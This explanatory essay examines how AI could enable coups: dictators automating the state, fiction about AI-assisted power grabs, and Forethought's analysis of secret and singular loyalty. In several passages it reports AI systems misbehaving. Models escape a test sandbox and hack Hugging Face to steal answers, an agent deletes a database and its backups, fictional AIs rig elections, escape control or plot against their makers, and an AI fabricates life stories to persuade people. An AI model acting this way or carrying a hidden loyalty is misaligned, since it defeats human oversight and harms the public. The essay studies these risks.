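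A ruler who knows who is disloyal still has to act against them. Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that rulers continue to depend on people for coercion, and that those people can shirk, disobey or change sides. For example, the person who arrests a disloyal police chief will probably be another police officer. This dependence is why replacing them all with AI appeals to rulers.

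### Replacing officials

Gunitsky and Schneier begin their article with a protest on Russian television. In March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an editor called Marina Ovsyannikova ran onto the set of Channel One's evening news with a sign telling viewers not to believe propaganda. Gunitsky and Schneier write that nobody has protested against the war on Russian television since, partly because of tighter security and fear (the article's opening is included in Schneier's *Essays*, 2026).

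In October 2024 Margarita Simonyan, who runs the state network RT, said that a "significant proportion" of its presenters did not exist and that AI had produced their faces and voices. A month later she told the newspaper Vedomosti that she liked them because they need no salary or insurance, they don't ring her in tears at night, and the police won't raid their homes. Meduza's *At the Margaritas of madness* (2024) translates the interview, in which Simonyan also described her new novel, about a ruined Earth where an AI controls everything and people reach it through a chip in the hand.

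How many such presenters RT has is unclear. Simonyan is a professional propagandist and gave no number, and Techdirt's *Editor in Chief of RT, Russia’s Main Propaganda Network, Says Many of Its Presenters Are AI-Generated* (2024) questions whether to believe her. Russian state media have certainly broadcast some AI programmes. 404 Media's *Russian State TV Launches AI-Generated News Satire Show* describes the satire show and a series by the state agency Sputnik, in which an AI version of the philosopher Alexander Dugin comments on the news in English.

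Replacing every presenter with AI would not have removed Ovsyannikova, who was an editor. AI presenters also give the people who operate them a new way to act against the ruler. Simonyan said that RT had made English versions of Putin's best-known speeches in his own voice, and that listeners couldn't tell the difference. When the interviewer asked whether Putin had approved this, she replied, "I didn't brief him on it." The speeches were real and Simonyan is loyal, but a less loyal editor could use the same software to make Putin appear to say something he never said.

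The Russian plan to replace officials is much less detailed than the one for presenters. According to Gunitsky, the minister for digital development told a Moscow forum in 2025 that AI could replace half of the country's officials, "maybe slightly more". This was an opinion about what is possible, and it included no deadline or list of jobs. Russia is also poorly placed to replace officials with AI. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, judges that the country is not yet using AI to its full potential, and reports that sanctions force it to import chips through semi-legal schemes at inflated prices.

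The United Arab Emirates has money and chips, and in April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the government would deploy "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own, across half of its sectors and operations within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* calls this a world first, although Albania had already given an AI system the title of minister. Gunitsky writes that agents will "take over" half of federal operations, which goes further than the announcement, since a ministry could deploy an agent to draft replies to licence applications and still have a person sign every reply.

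Since then, the government has mostly been preparing. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* reports that ministers approved a list of services to convert first, covering those for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. They also approved a programme to train 80,000 federal employees to use AI agents, which suggests that the government isn't about to dismiss them. Gulf News' *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* reports that officials later attended a workshop on FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries will develop their agents. Automating tasks such as trade licence renewal may save time, but it does little to protect a ruler from a coup. That protection depends on officials in the army, the police and the intelligence services, which the four categories don't include.

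The Emirati government is further along in monitoring its officials' work. Middle East AI News reports in *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government* that an AI system already tracks more than 150 million data points a month on government performance and produces over 50,000 "insights" a year.

### The engineers behind the machine

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that automation would free a dictator from unreliable people, because AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and rulers can't judge the engineers' work. A dictator who got rid of thousands of untrustworthy officials would therefore depend on a few specialists who were even harder to check. Gunitsky and Schneier call these specialists *digital praetorians*, after the guard that protected Roman emperors but by the second century was auctioning the empire to the highest bidder. Simonyan seems to be in this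 position already. She said that developing RT's own AI was easy for the IT team but hard for her, "since I don't understand any of it".

Engineers could do serious damage without openly disobeying. They decide which threats a system flags and how it presents them, and they could change whose posts disappear or who gets arrested. In June 2023, when the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent his troops towards Moscow, Putin depended on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky and Schneier imagine a future revolt in which the warnings come through software, and engineers who have made a deal with the challenger delay the alerts by a few hours. The ruler might never find out whether the delay was treason or a technical fault.

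A small group can also keep a secret more easily. If each member of a plot had a 5% chance of giving it away, a plot of 12 people would stay secret a little more than half the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54), but a plot of 100 would stay secret less than 1% of the time. But engineers have no troops, so they need an ally who has some. A ruler could also employ two teams to check each other, as dictators have long done with rival security services. This would help, provided the ruler could tell which team was right when they disagreed.

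Gunitsky cites Russia's treatment of its IT specialists, who began to leave in 2022, as evidence that governments already feel this dependence. The Kremlin responded with concessions rather than threats. It deferred their conscription, excused them from the mobilisation that autumn, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes. Gunitsky argues that the concessions were this broad because a government can't know in advance which few engineers it will need, so it has to keep all of them. But any country at war would want to keep the people who run its banks and phone networks. Russia's concessions don't show that programmers had power over Putin, only that they were scarce.

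### Engineers who work for someone else

Most dictatorships can't build the strongest AI systems and will have to rent them, so many of the people with the power to protect or overthrow their rulers will be foreigners. For example, OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies subject to American law, will operate the Emirates' largest AI project, a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi.

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could cut off foreign users from American AI models. Anthropic released its Fable model on June 9. Schneier recounts that three days later the government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from it. Anthropic had no way to tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone. Gunitsky adds that the order covered the company's two most advanced models and that the government lifted it on June 30. A state that had handed half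 its operations to those models would have lost them for two and a half weeks.

The order wasn't aimed at dictators, and Washington might hesitate to do this to a partner with a large American data centre. Rulers can also protect themselves by running downloadable models, such as DeepSeek's, on their own computers, where no foreign government can switch them off remotely. Rulers who do this give up access to the best American models and have to rely on local engineers again.

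Some rulers may prefer to have foreigners run their AI. Gunitsky points out that rulers have long used foreign guards to protect themselves against coups. Byzantine emperors had the Varangian Guard, and in 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid Erik Prince's company half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion. A foreign engineer is unlikely to want the throne or to have a relative in the army who does. Renting AI from abroad would lower the risk of a palace coup, but it would raise the risk that another government turns the system off.

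Russia's government worries about foreign AI for a different reason. On December 2, 2026, a Kremlin official, Boris Rapoport, told a congress of political consultants that the state must quickly build its preferred ideology into AI. Meduza's *Ethics abroad, control at home* (2026) reports that, by his count, more than half of the Russians who use AI rely on foreign models. Russia's government is a long way from running its ministries on its own AI, since it can't get most of these users to choose it.

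### Whether AI could maintain itself

All of this assumes that AI will keep needing engineers. Gunitsky thinks it will "for the foreseeable future", but mentions in passing a prominent AI researcher who was convinced the systems would soon be fully autonomous. If the researcher is right, the digital praetorians are a temporary problem. Forethought takes this possibility seriously and warns of AI workforces with *singular loyalty*, which would put one leader's orders above the law.

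Several events in 2026 supported the researcher. Maintaining an AI system is largely software work, and according to Amodei, AI was already writing most of the software at the big AI companies by June. In April, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find security flaws in operating systems, including some that thousands of developers had missed, and turn them into working attacks without expert guidance. In July, OpenAI models taking a hacking test that was supposed to be isolated got onto the internet and broke into another company, Hugging Face. According to Schneier, the attack continued over a weekend, involved thousands of actions from many temporary servers, and looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group. Systems that can do this could probably do much of what a ruler's engineers do, so "the foreseeable future" may not be very long.

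The same events are bad news for a dictator who wants obedience. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, though nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. In April, an AI agent at another company ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted the company's database and all its backups. Something similar happens in another of Lem's robot fables, where a machine on the moon is supposed to perform an "electrojump", but a transmission error turns it into an "electrodragon" that threatens the whole planet. The ruler would also still need people for jobs that software can't do alone, such as making chips and replacing failed hardware, although these workers would find it harder than the engineers to hide a warning from the ruler.

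The dispute depends on whether AI could maintain itself, because that determines whose cooperation a ruler would still need. As long as AI needs engineers, a dictator who automates the state greatly concentrates power, but a few people can still refuse to cooperate, leak information or quietly sabotage the system. If AI could maintain itself and reliably obeyed, that last human check would disappear, along with the loyalty-competence trade-off. It is hard to see who inside the country could then reverse the arrangement. If AI could maintain itself but did not reliably obey, the ruler would risk an AI takeover.

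A ruler would struggle to tell obedient AI from disobedient AI. Checking a system's loyalty is technical work, and a dictator who had dismissed the engineers would have to ask the AI to do it. Lem's fable therefore fits self-maintaining AI better than it fits the argument about engineers that Gunitsky uses it to introduce. Murdas has no praetorians because he has killed everyone who might have become one, so nobody is left to wake him when a conspiracy begins inside the machine he has turned himself into.

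## Stories in which a small group takes power with an AI

Some stories about the danger of AI involve a machine revolt, as in Lem's tale of King Murdas, but in others the machine obeys and the people who command it take power. Stories of the second kind include a 1966 novel, a 2014 superhero film, a physicist's 2017 tale and a 2025 forecast. Of these four, only the novel was meant to make readers cheer for the people taking power.

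### The computer that ran a revolution

Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) takes place in 2075 on the Moon, a penal colony of three million people, most of them discharged convicts or their descendants. A Warden governs it for the Lunar Authority, an Earth-based agency that mainly wants grain. The Authority runs almost everything there, including the telephones, through one large computer, because that is cheaper than keeping several. The computer has become self-aware, and only Mannie, the technician who repairs it, has noticed. He calls it Mike.

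Mike calculates that the grain exports will lead to food riots in seven years and cannibalism in nine. Mannie, the agitator Wyoming Knott and the old professor Bernardo de la Paz then form a secret cell to overthrow the Authority. Mike estimates that they have a one in seven chance of succeeding.

A conspiracy normally needs messengers, spies, a treasurer and a leader, any of whom can betray it. Mike does all these jobs. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, Mike arranges secret communications, reads the Warden's files and, at the professor's suggestion, invents the revolution's leader, Adam Selene. Shmoop's *The Moon is a Harsh Mistress Chapter 9 Summary* describes Mike also laundering money into a front company. When more party members need to reach Selene, Mike gives him a face, an office and a secretary called Ursula that exist only on video. After the rebels overthrow the Warden,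 Mike buys them time by imitating him in messages to Earth.

Mike also counts the votes. While Mannie and the professor are on Earth, Knott and Mike draw up a list of candidates for a new Congress of about 300 members. More than 2,000 people stand. Voters tell a bank clerk their choice, the clerk punches it into the bank's computer, and a clearing house in Luna City adds up the totals. Mannie comes home to learn that he has won by 7,000 votes and that 86% of the cell's candidates got in. Knowing Mike, he wonders whether the real number was 700, "or just my family and friends". Heinlein hints strongly that Mike rigged the election but doesn't confirm it. Mannie decides not to raise his suspicion with Knott, who goes on to chair the new Congress, because she will play her part better if she doesn't suspect anything.

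The professor is untroubled. He says kings once needed God's blessing, so somebody had to make sure God blessed the right candidate, and the same now goes for the will of the people. He admits that only a minority of colonists support the revolution and most don't care either way. On Earth he insulted the negotiators because he feared they would offer a compromise people at home might accept.

The novelist Jo Walton, in Reactor's *A self-aware computer and a revolution on the moon* (2010), concludes that "this is really a coup." The revolution fits the definition of an AI-enabled coup except, perhaps, for the word "illegitimate", since nobody on the Moon had elected the Warden and removing him took nothing away from voters. An essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, still admires the novel as the story of a colony that becomes "a people capable of governing itself." When Earth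 sends troops, ordinary men, women and children wipe them out, taking three times as many casualties, so it is hard to doubt that they wanted independence, but much less clear whether they wanted these particular leaders.

The Authority could have stopped the plot by disconnecting the computer, Mike, but it didn't know Mike had taken sides, and it needed Mike to run the Moon. An attack from Earth eventually knocks Mike offline. Mannie aims the colony's catapult by hand and the rebels still win, but Mike never speaks again. Walton thinks Heinlein had to kill Mike, because a computer that rigged elections and controlled the phones would have become a worse dictator than the Warden. A reader replied that Mike was dangerous mainly because it was secret, and that the new state could have revealed it and cut its links to heavy weapons. That seems a better solution, but Mannie would have had to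 confess that Adam Selene never existed and that the election might have been faked.

The revolution partly disappoints even its narrator. Mannie tells the story years later, and in its first sentence the Luna City council is moving to license and tax food vendors. The Heinlein Society's *Heinlein Reader’s Discussion Group* (2001) notes that the government now controls life on the Moon more tightly than the Authority did. But Heinlein complains about taxes and meddling, and nobody in the novel suggests that the trouble began with a rigged vote.

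### Twenty million names

The plotters in *Captain America: The Winter Soldier* (2014), directed by Anthony and Joe Russo, are plainly villains. S.H.I.E.L.D., a security agency, is about to launch three flying aircraft carriers that will find terrorists by satellite and kill them before they can act. The agency's director, Nick Fury, boasts that their guns can kill a thousand people a minute. He doesn't know that Hydra, an organisation that grew out of Nazi Germany, has had members inside S.H.I.E.L.D. since the agency was founded. Alexander Pierce, the senior official who leads them, plans to use the carriers to kill anyone who might oppose Hydra in future.

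An algorithm designed by Arnim Zola, a Hydra scientist, picks the victims. It predicts what people will do from their bank records, medical histories, voting patterns, emails, phone calls and exam scores. One conspirator names a television presenter in Cairo and a star pupil in Iowa as examples of targets. Pierce is willing to kill 20 million people, about one in 350, to bring order to seven billion. The killings would take about two weeks at a thousand a minute.

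An organisation relying only on people would need an enormous secret police to compile such a list and an army of killers to work through it. The Khmer Rouge, for example, had to recruit its killers. Hydra only needs the agency's staff to finish a project that most of them believe is for fighting terrorism. The carriers have what analysts of AI call a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one actor while appearing to serve the official users.

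Steve Rogers, Captain America, tells the staff over the loudspeakers that they are really working for Hydra. A frightened technician then refuses to launch the carriers, even with a Hydra agent's gun to his head. His refusal is much like Kwak's in Seoul, but it achieves almost nothing because the agent can start the launch himself. The heroes have to board all three carriers and replace a control chip in each, after which the ships destroy one another. Natasha Romanoff, a S.H.I.E.L.D. agent, publishes the agency's secrets along with Hydra's.

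Rogers objects to the carriers before he has heard of any conspiracy, because he thinks punishment should come after the crime. Once he learns of the conspiracy, he insists on shutting down the whole agency. This is a stricter standard of legitimacy than in most thrillers, since he would reject the weapon even if honest people controlled it. But the film makes his position easier to hold by revealing the plotters as heirs of the Nazis, so nobody has to decide whether the carriers would have been acceptable under Fury.

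### The Omega Team

Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tells a story about far more likeable conspirators in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Nautilus reprinted the story as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omegas are a research team inside a technology company, whose chief executive chose them for their idealism as well as their talent. They are convinced that if they don't build superhuman AI first, someone worse will. They start their AI, Prometheus, at nine on a Friday morning, and it spends the day redesigning itself.

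By that night Prometheus is good enough to earn money on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace where people do small jobs such as transcribing recordings. It can do about half the kinds of job on offer, so the Omegas have its software do them under thousands of invented names. For every dollar they spend on renting Amazon's computers, they earn more than two on the marketplace, usually within eight hours. They limit their earnings to about $1 million a day to avoid attention.

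Next the Omegas need a bigger business. Computer games would pay well, but they run on customers' own machines, and the Omegas fear that Prometheus might use one to escape. They choose animated films instead, so that nobody will ask who the actors are. Their media company claims to buy its series from small studios in places like Yakutsk, which few journalists will visit. Within three months it takes in more than $100 million a day.

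The profits pay for technology firms around the world, which lawyers connect to the Omegas through chains of intermediaries. Prometheus writes research reports for the firms' scientists, who believe the reports come from colleagues at other sites. The firms' robots gradually replace most workers in manufacturing, transport, farming and other industries, and the firms then hire many of these workers for community projects. Before this, the poorest half of humanity earned about 4% of the world's income, so the Omegas can win a lot of gratitude with a modest share of their profits.

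The Omegas turn to politics last. Within a year of the launch, they open free news channels without advertising, including separate ones for each side in divided countries. They use the channels first to earn trust with good reporting and then, about two years after the launch, to promote a programme of seven slogans, five of which (such as tax cuts and open borders) weaken national governments. Parties with this programme win repeated landslides with candidates whom Prometheus has secretly selected. A charity funded by the Omegas' companies ends up with a larger budget than all the world's governments combined and gradually becomes a world government. The few dictators who refuse to be bought fall to coups or uprisings.

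Prometheus replaces surprisingly few of the people in this plot. Journalists, engineers, lawyers, spokespeople and voters all help the Omegas, and nobody threatens them. They can carry out Prometheus's plan without knowing what it is for. As in Xinjiang, few of the steps look wrong to the person taking them, and a reporter on an honest corruption story has no reason to refuse. The Omegas themselves are the main people who could stop the plot. But their chief executive fears that governments would kidnap the Omegas or steal their code if they discovered the plot, and a suspicious investigator might have made progress by tracing the money.

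The Omegas won't let Prometheus run a game on a stranger's computer, yet they take its advice about which politicians to bribe and whom to groom for office. This is a large gap in their precautions, because advice might have been all Prometheus needed if it had wanted power for itself. According to Impett's *Prometheus Wired*, Tegmark insists that Prometheus would sooner or later escape the Omegas' control, in which case they would have brought about an AI takeover by accident.

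Tegmark doesn't condemn the Omegas. Most voters in the tale feel their lives are improving, wars become rare, and nobody tampers with the ballots. But the voters don't know who is behind the news channels or the parties, so they never get to decide whether the Omegas should rule. Tegmark ends the tale when the Omegas win, without revealing what they plan to do with the world, and asks readers whether they would want something like this to happen.

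### The committee and its members

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month forecast in the form of a story. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds an AI called Agent-4 that works against the company. After a whistleblower leaks the evidence, the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. In the less frightening of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers replace Agent-4 with AI whose reasoning they can read, then build a superintelligence that does what it is supposed to do, which leaves the question of who gives it orders.

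By this point in *AI 2027*, few people are in a position to take power. The President has used emergency powers to close the AI projects of OpenBrain's five main American rivals, and OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power has risen from 20% to 50%. The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President, and some of them fantasise about taking over the world. An executive might justify this to himself by thinking that the President will soon make the AIs personally loyal, so somebody has to act first. The President might justify it by thinking that nobody voted for the executive. The scenario also quotes a real email that Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI, sent to Elon Musk and Sam Altman, warning against "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to".

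One person could take over by starting with ordinary authority. Suppose OpenBrain's written rules instruct its AIs to follow orders from the chief executive, who then orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive alone. This would probably be legal, so AIs that respect the law might comply. The new AIs build their successors with the same loyalty, and these AIs eventually run government offices and the army's drones and robots. A President could instead start by claiming command of military AI as commander-in-chief. In either case, AI replaces researchers who might have objected to the change and, later, soldiers who might have refused to fire.

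Nobody in the story tries to give the AIs a secret loyalty. The would-be dictators worry that their allies or the AIs might betray them, and researchers who can read an AI's reasoning would have a good chance of spotting such a loyalty. The committee then makes the plot harder by requiring all its members to approve any change to the AIs' rules and by letting them all read one another's conversations with the AIs. These precautions are sensible, but they protect the members from one another more than they protect the public from the committee, because neither rule would stop the members if they all agreed to take power.

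The public knows very little about this. The Vice President is running for president, and when voters ask him who controls the AIs, he describes a group of experts but gives no details. OpenBrain releases a superhuman AI that it has secretly instructed to improve public feeling about AI. Still, the committee gives both parties equal access to AI advice during the 2028 election, partly on principle and partly because somebody might talk to the press. The Vice President wins a mostly fair vote.

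*AI 2027* treats this arrangement as unstable because people would eventually notice that a committee held the real power and demand it back. The committee would then have to give up that power or end democracy. Congress could do little against a united committee that commanded all the AIs. If the members disagreed, the AIs would not serve only one side, and Congress could regain some control. The scenario calls both outcomes plausible, although a short summary on its website labels this ending more bluntly as "OpenBrain Committee takeover".

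The committee's power depends on OpenBrain having no serious competitor. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) drops that assumption, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. Those rivals make a quiet takeover by one company harder, but they offer less protection against a government that merges the companies, as the President does in the original. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a verified slowdown in which several companies in several countries would instead advance together. The proposal counts concentrated AI power among the dangers of moving too fast.

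### Why Heinlein's plotters get away with it

Mannie's cell and the Omegas have more in common than the writers' opinions of them suggest. Both invent people, hide money in front companies and secretly choose the winners of elections. A computer also decides the vote count for Mannie's cell, as the AI Samaritan does in *Person of Interest*. The Omegas don't do this, so judged by methods alone, Mannie's cell should probably be the less popular group.

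In *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, the Authority treats the colonists as a labour force, and its policy will starve them, so a reader can excuse a lot of the revolutionaries' cheating. By contrast, the Omegas take power from elected governments as well as from dictators, and the committee in *AI 2027* can take it from a working democracy. Even with the colonists' good cause, the rigged election is harder to excuse, because the Warden had already fallen and the revolutionary cell was using Mike, the novel's AI, against other colonists.

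Heinlein also lets Mannie tell the story. Mannie is funny, modest and fond of Mike, and he never wanted to be in politics. The ambitious committee members in *AI 2027* have reasons that sound just as good to them, but readers see those reasons from outside and can tell how convenient they are. The Omegas' belief that someone worse would otherwise get there first may be sincere and true, but a less idealistic team would say the same thing.

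In these stories, election fraud becomes less necessary as the AI becomes more capable. Mike has to alter the vote totals. Prometheus doesn't need to, because it has influenced what voters know and whom they can choose. In *AI 2027*, the committee can allow a mostly fair election and still command the AIs that run much of the government and the army. Laws against electoral fraud could be used against Mike's fraud if someone checked the totals, but they would do little about the other two cases.

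Some of the change in attitude may come from experience with computers. One of Walton's readers remarked that Mike's election looked very different once real elections used voting machines. Walton loved the book at fifteen and cried when Mike died. She cried again on rereading it, but also thought that he could not have been allowed to live.

Most of these stories about people taking power also raise the possibility that the machine will revolt. The critic Algis Budrys suggested in 1966 that Mike might have been manipulating the rebels for its own benefit, which would explain why it stopped talking to them once they had won. Prometheus eventually escapes, and Agent-4 is already plotting when the committee first meets. Only Hydra's carriers have no aims of their own, and they fire on one another after someone changes their chips.

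## The analysis of AI-enabled coups

In fiction, conspirators can use a machine in place of the soldiers, officials and accomplices that real conspirators need. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Forethought's Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar work out how a small group might do this in a real country, including an established democracy. They expect the danger to come mostly from people who already hold high positions, such as heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. Most of these people wouldn't start out planning a coup. They might only want somewhat more power, or fear someone else having it, and later find themselves able to take full control.

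### How a tenth of an army can win

Plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, even though a plotter who controls a tenth of an army seems hopelessly outgunned. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson explains how such a small faction can win. He draws on *Seizing Power* (2014) by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who sees a military coup as a coordination problem among soldiers. Hardly any soldiers want to fight the rest of their army, so when someone challenges the government, each tries to end up on the winning side. The outcome depends on what the other soldiers do, so each soldier has to guess which side the others will join.

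A simple model shows why a soldier's opinion of the government may matter so little. Let p be the soldier's estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds, F the punishment for joining a coup that fails, and S the punishment for resisting one that succeeds. A single soldier can't change the result, so joining is safer whenever:

p × S > (1 − p) × F

If the two punishments are equal, a soldier who only wants to stay safe should join the coup as soon as success looks more likely than not, even if they hate the plotters. An army can therefore keep a government it dislikes in power for years because everyone expects everyone else to obey, and it can take only hours to abandon a government it likes.

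Plotters therefore work hard to raise p. They capture the radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, without exaggerating so much that listeners stop believing them. They occupy important buildings. If nobody contradicts them, the silence becomes further evidence that they have won. Singh also describes plotters who call the top commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone in the room has already agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. Some commanders may have agreed and others may only have sounded sympathetic, but it is dangerous to be the first to object. On this theory, the vote against martial law in Seoul probably mattered beyond its legal effect, because every soldier learned from it that Yoon had not won.

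Winning over the army isn't always enough. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which the new rulers were so unpopular throughout society that they eventually handed power back. A leader already in office can take a slower route, the self-coup, by filling the courts and the legislature with loyalists and moving those institutions' powers to the presidency. Venezuela had been a democracy for decades before its leaders did this. Davidson considers mature democracies well protected against military coups but much less so against self-coups, even without AI.

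A plotter wouldn't have to persuade robots to join a coup, and wouldn't need many of them. Davidson suggests that secret control of 10% of an automated army could be enough if the other 90% were set to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. That setting would keep the rest of the army from opposing the plotters, even though it sounds safe for armed machines that can't tell whose orders are legal.

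### Millions or billions of workers

Forethought's argument is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at things like designing weapons, hacking, persuading people and planning strategy. To estimate how much of this labour one company could command by 2030, Forethought starts from a forecast by the research group Epoch AI. It gives the largest AI company the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a widely used AI chip. Each performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and the company would get about 40% of that in practice:

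10⁸ × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10²² ≈ 10²³ calculations per second

Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If an AI system needed as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between 1 million (10²³ / 10¹⁷) and 10 billion (10²³ / 10¹³) copies. Forethought thinks the upper end is more plausible, partly because recent progress in AI suggests that the lower estimates are closer to the truth.

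The copies would also work longer hours. A year has 8,760 hours and the average American worker works about 1,800, so each copy would work almost five times as many. That makes the company's AI workforce equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion people, compared with about 20 million people worldwide who work in research and development.

The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does. The estimate also assumes the company uses all its chips to run these copies, although it would want some for training new models. But a coup wouldn't require billions of workers. Even 5 million copies would be nearly forty times the peak staff of the Manhattan Project, and nobody would have to convince them that the work was acceptable. The company could also run fewer copies at higher speed. A copy that thought 100 times as fast as a person would do 300 working days of thinking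 in 24 hours.

These figures cover cognitive work, but replacing soldiers and factory workers would also require robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. It acknowledges that robots able to match people at every task are still some way off.

### Robots that obey the president

*Singular loyalty* doesn't require deception. In one of Forethought's examples, an army buys robots to replace soldiers while tension with a rival is rising. The head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Everyone is in a hurry, and the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In some situations the robots will therefore carry out an illegal order, possibly one that makes a coup succeed.

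Davidson thinks singular loyalty could be enough for a coup on its own. A president wouldn't need advice from a brilliant AI, because the plan is obvious. Drones have never checked whether an order is legal before following it, so the president could present an obedient robot army as normal practice. Davidson believes such an army would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but isn't confident that the text forbids it, since its drafters made no provision for robots. The president could also take power without ordering a massacre. Davidson imagines one who ignores the courts and the legislature a little more each time, sends drones to clear the streets when people protest, and uses AI to replace officials who refuse to cooperate.

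Forethought's other examples involve no weapons. A popular president replaces civil servants with AI that puts presidential directives first and makes only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press objects, but the courts, under pressure, allow the change. At an AI company, managers replace senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. Some of the engineers want it to have ethical limits too, but the managers argue successfully that these would slow the work down. The AI will then do harmful things that no law forbids, and there could be many of these, since few legislators have thought about how someone might corrupt an AI model.

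Leaders have some reason not to create an obedient army, because the next president, who may be an opponent, would inherit it. Forethought points out that George Washington and most of his successors declined to seek a third term when they could have, and that the US Senate has kept the filibuster (which lets a minority block most bills) although a simple majority could abolish it. But this restraint depends on leaders expecting to leave office, and a robot army might change that expectation.

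### Hidden loyalties

The head of a company can't openly claim command of an army, so the danger in that case comes mainly from *secret loyalty*. Forethought compares a secretly loyal AI to a human spy, and gives the example of a military robot that passes every security test and later takes part in a coup. Unlike a backdoored model, which misbehaves in response to a few preset inputs, a secretly loyal system would serve its real master's interests flexibly, even in situations nobody had foreseen.

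In April 2025, hidden loyalties in AI systems were mostly a worry about the future. Researchers had trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but Forethought judged the deception basic and easy to discover. It also thought that corrupting a prominent model would take so much technical work that somebody would notice. As AI takes over AI research, fewer people will be able to notice, and each generation of systems could pass a hidden loyalty on to the next, as in *AI 2027*, until a few corrupted systems had produced a whole AI workforce.

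It is unclear whether inspectors could find such a loyalty. Forethought worries that they might have weaker AI than the company they inspect, or too little access to its models and training data. But inspectors' tools will improve too, and Forethought doesn't claim that hiding a loyalty is inherently easier than finding one.

### Access that nobody else has

*Exclusive access* could arise in several ways. Rising costs may force most AI companies to stop competing, or a government may merge the remaining ones. A company that uses AI to do its research could also pull far ahead of its rivals. Within the leading company or agency, a few people could then keep the best systems to themselves, citing security, and most of their colleagues might find this reasonable.

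In Forethought's example, a government centralises AI development for national security and restricts access to the most dangerous capabilities. A few senior officials, including the president, keep access to the best hacking AI. Meanwhile, the army replaces many of its soldiers with robots. When the legislature opposes the president, he hacks into the robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. The restriction that makes this possible would have looked like a safety measure, because it keeps superhuman hacking tools away from terrorists.

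Davidson is less sure that exclusive access to AI would suffice without loyal machines. The most obvious use of that access would be to get advice on how to obtain such machines. To help much beyond that, AI would have to be very good at politics, and there is little evidence on whether it will be. An experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, where people invite others to change their minds, surprised Davidson. As he remembers it, an AI looked into each person's background, made up an emotional life story to suit them, and came close to the top 1% of commenters for persuasiveness. Filan adds that the experiment broke the forum's rules and will probably never be published. Davidson expects AI to become skilled at political strategy later than at coding or mathematics, because a strategist rarely gets quick and clear feedback.

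The three risk factors make one another worse. A chief executive who has replaced the staff with obedient AI has nobody left who might notice a secret loyalty being planted. If the company also has better AI than anyone else, outside inspectors may not find it either. A president with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to identify which of the army's systems would go along with a coup, then buy more of those. Fixing only one of the three is therefore risky. A law against openly loyal military robots, for example, would do little about secretly loyal ones.

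### Three routes to power

A coup using military AI is possible only after a government has deployed a lot of it. The plotters could then exploit a bad chain of command, a secret loyalty or a weakness in the software. Different models of robot might share weaknesses if the same AI designed most of them in a hurry, so a single attack could reach much of the army. This route replaces the most people, including the soldiers whose refusal has stopped past coups and the troops a rival general might use to reverse one.

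A company could instead build its own force. In Forethought's scenario, a company automates AI research and then the rest of its work, replacing all its employees, and raises trillions of dollars to build factories and general-purpose robots. The government decides that the company has become too powerful and tries to break it up. The chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key officials and patrol the capital. Private armies have been slow to build and hard to hide because they take so many people. Automated factories could run without workers who might reveal the plan, and those making civilian goods could switch to weapons when needed.

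The company would first have to grow enormously, which would be hard to miss. Forethought estimates that the world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, about half of all income. A company that captured a tenth of that by selling AI labour would take in $5 trillion, or 5% of world income. No company today earns even 1%, according to 80,000 Hours.

Democratic backsliding does not require robots. In Forethought's scenario, a head of state centralises AI development and gains sole access to an enormous AI workforce. His party wins landslides by using AI to tailor messages to voters, and he uses the same AI to watch the population and take selected opponents to court. He then stages a cyberattack, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Finally, he dissolves the legislature with little opposition.

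AI could make democratic backsliding easier even if nobody plans it. Many governments have legal powers that they seldom use because they lack staff, and cheap AI would let them use those powers in full, perhaps only against their enemies. Forethought fears that revenue from taxing AI companies could also make governments less accountable, as oil money tends to do, because they would not depend on ordinary taxpayers. Job losses and new political conflicts could add to turmoil, making coups and backsliding more likely.

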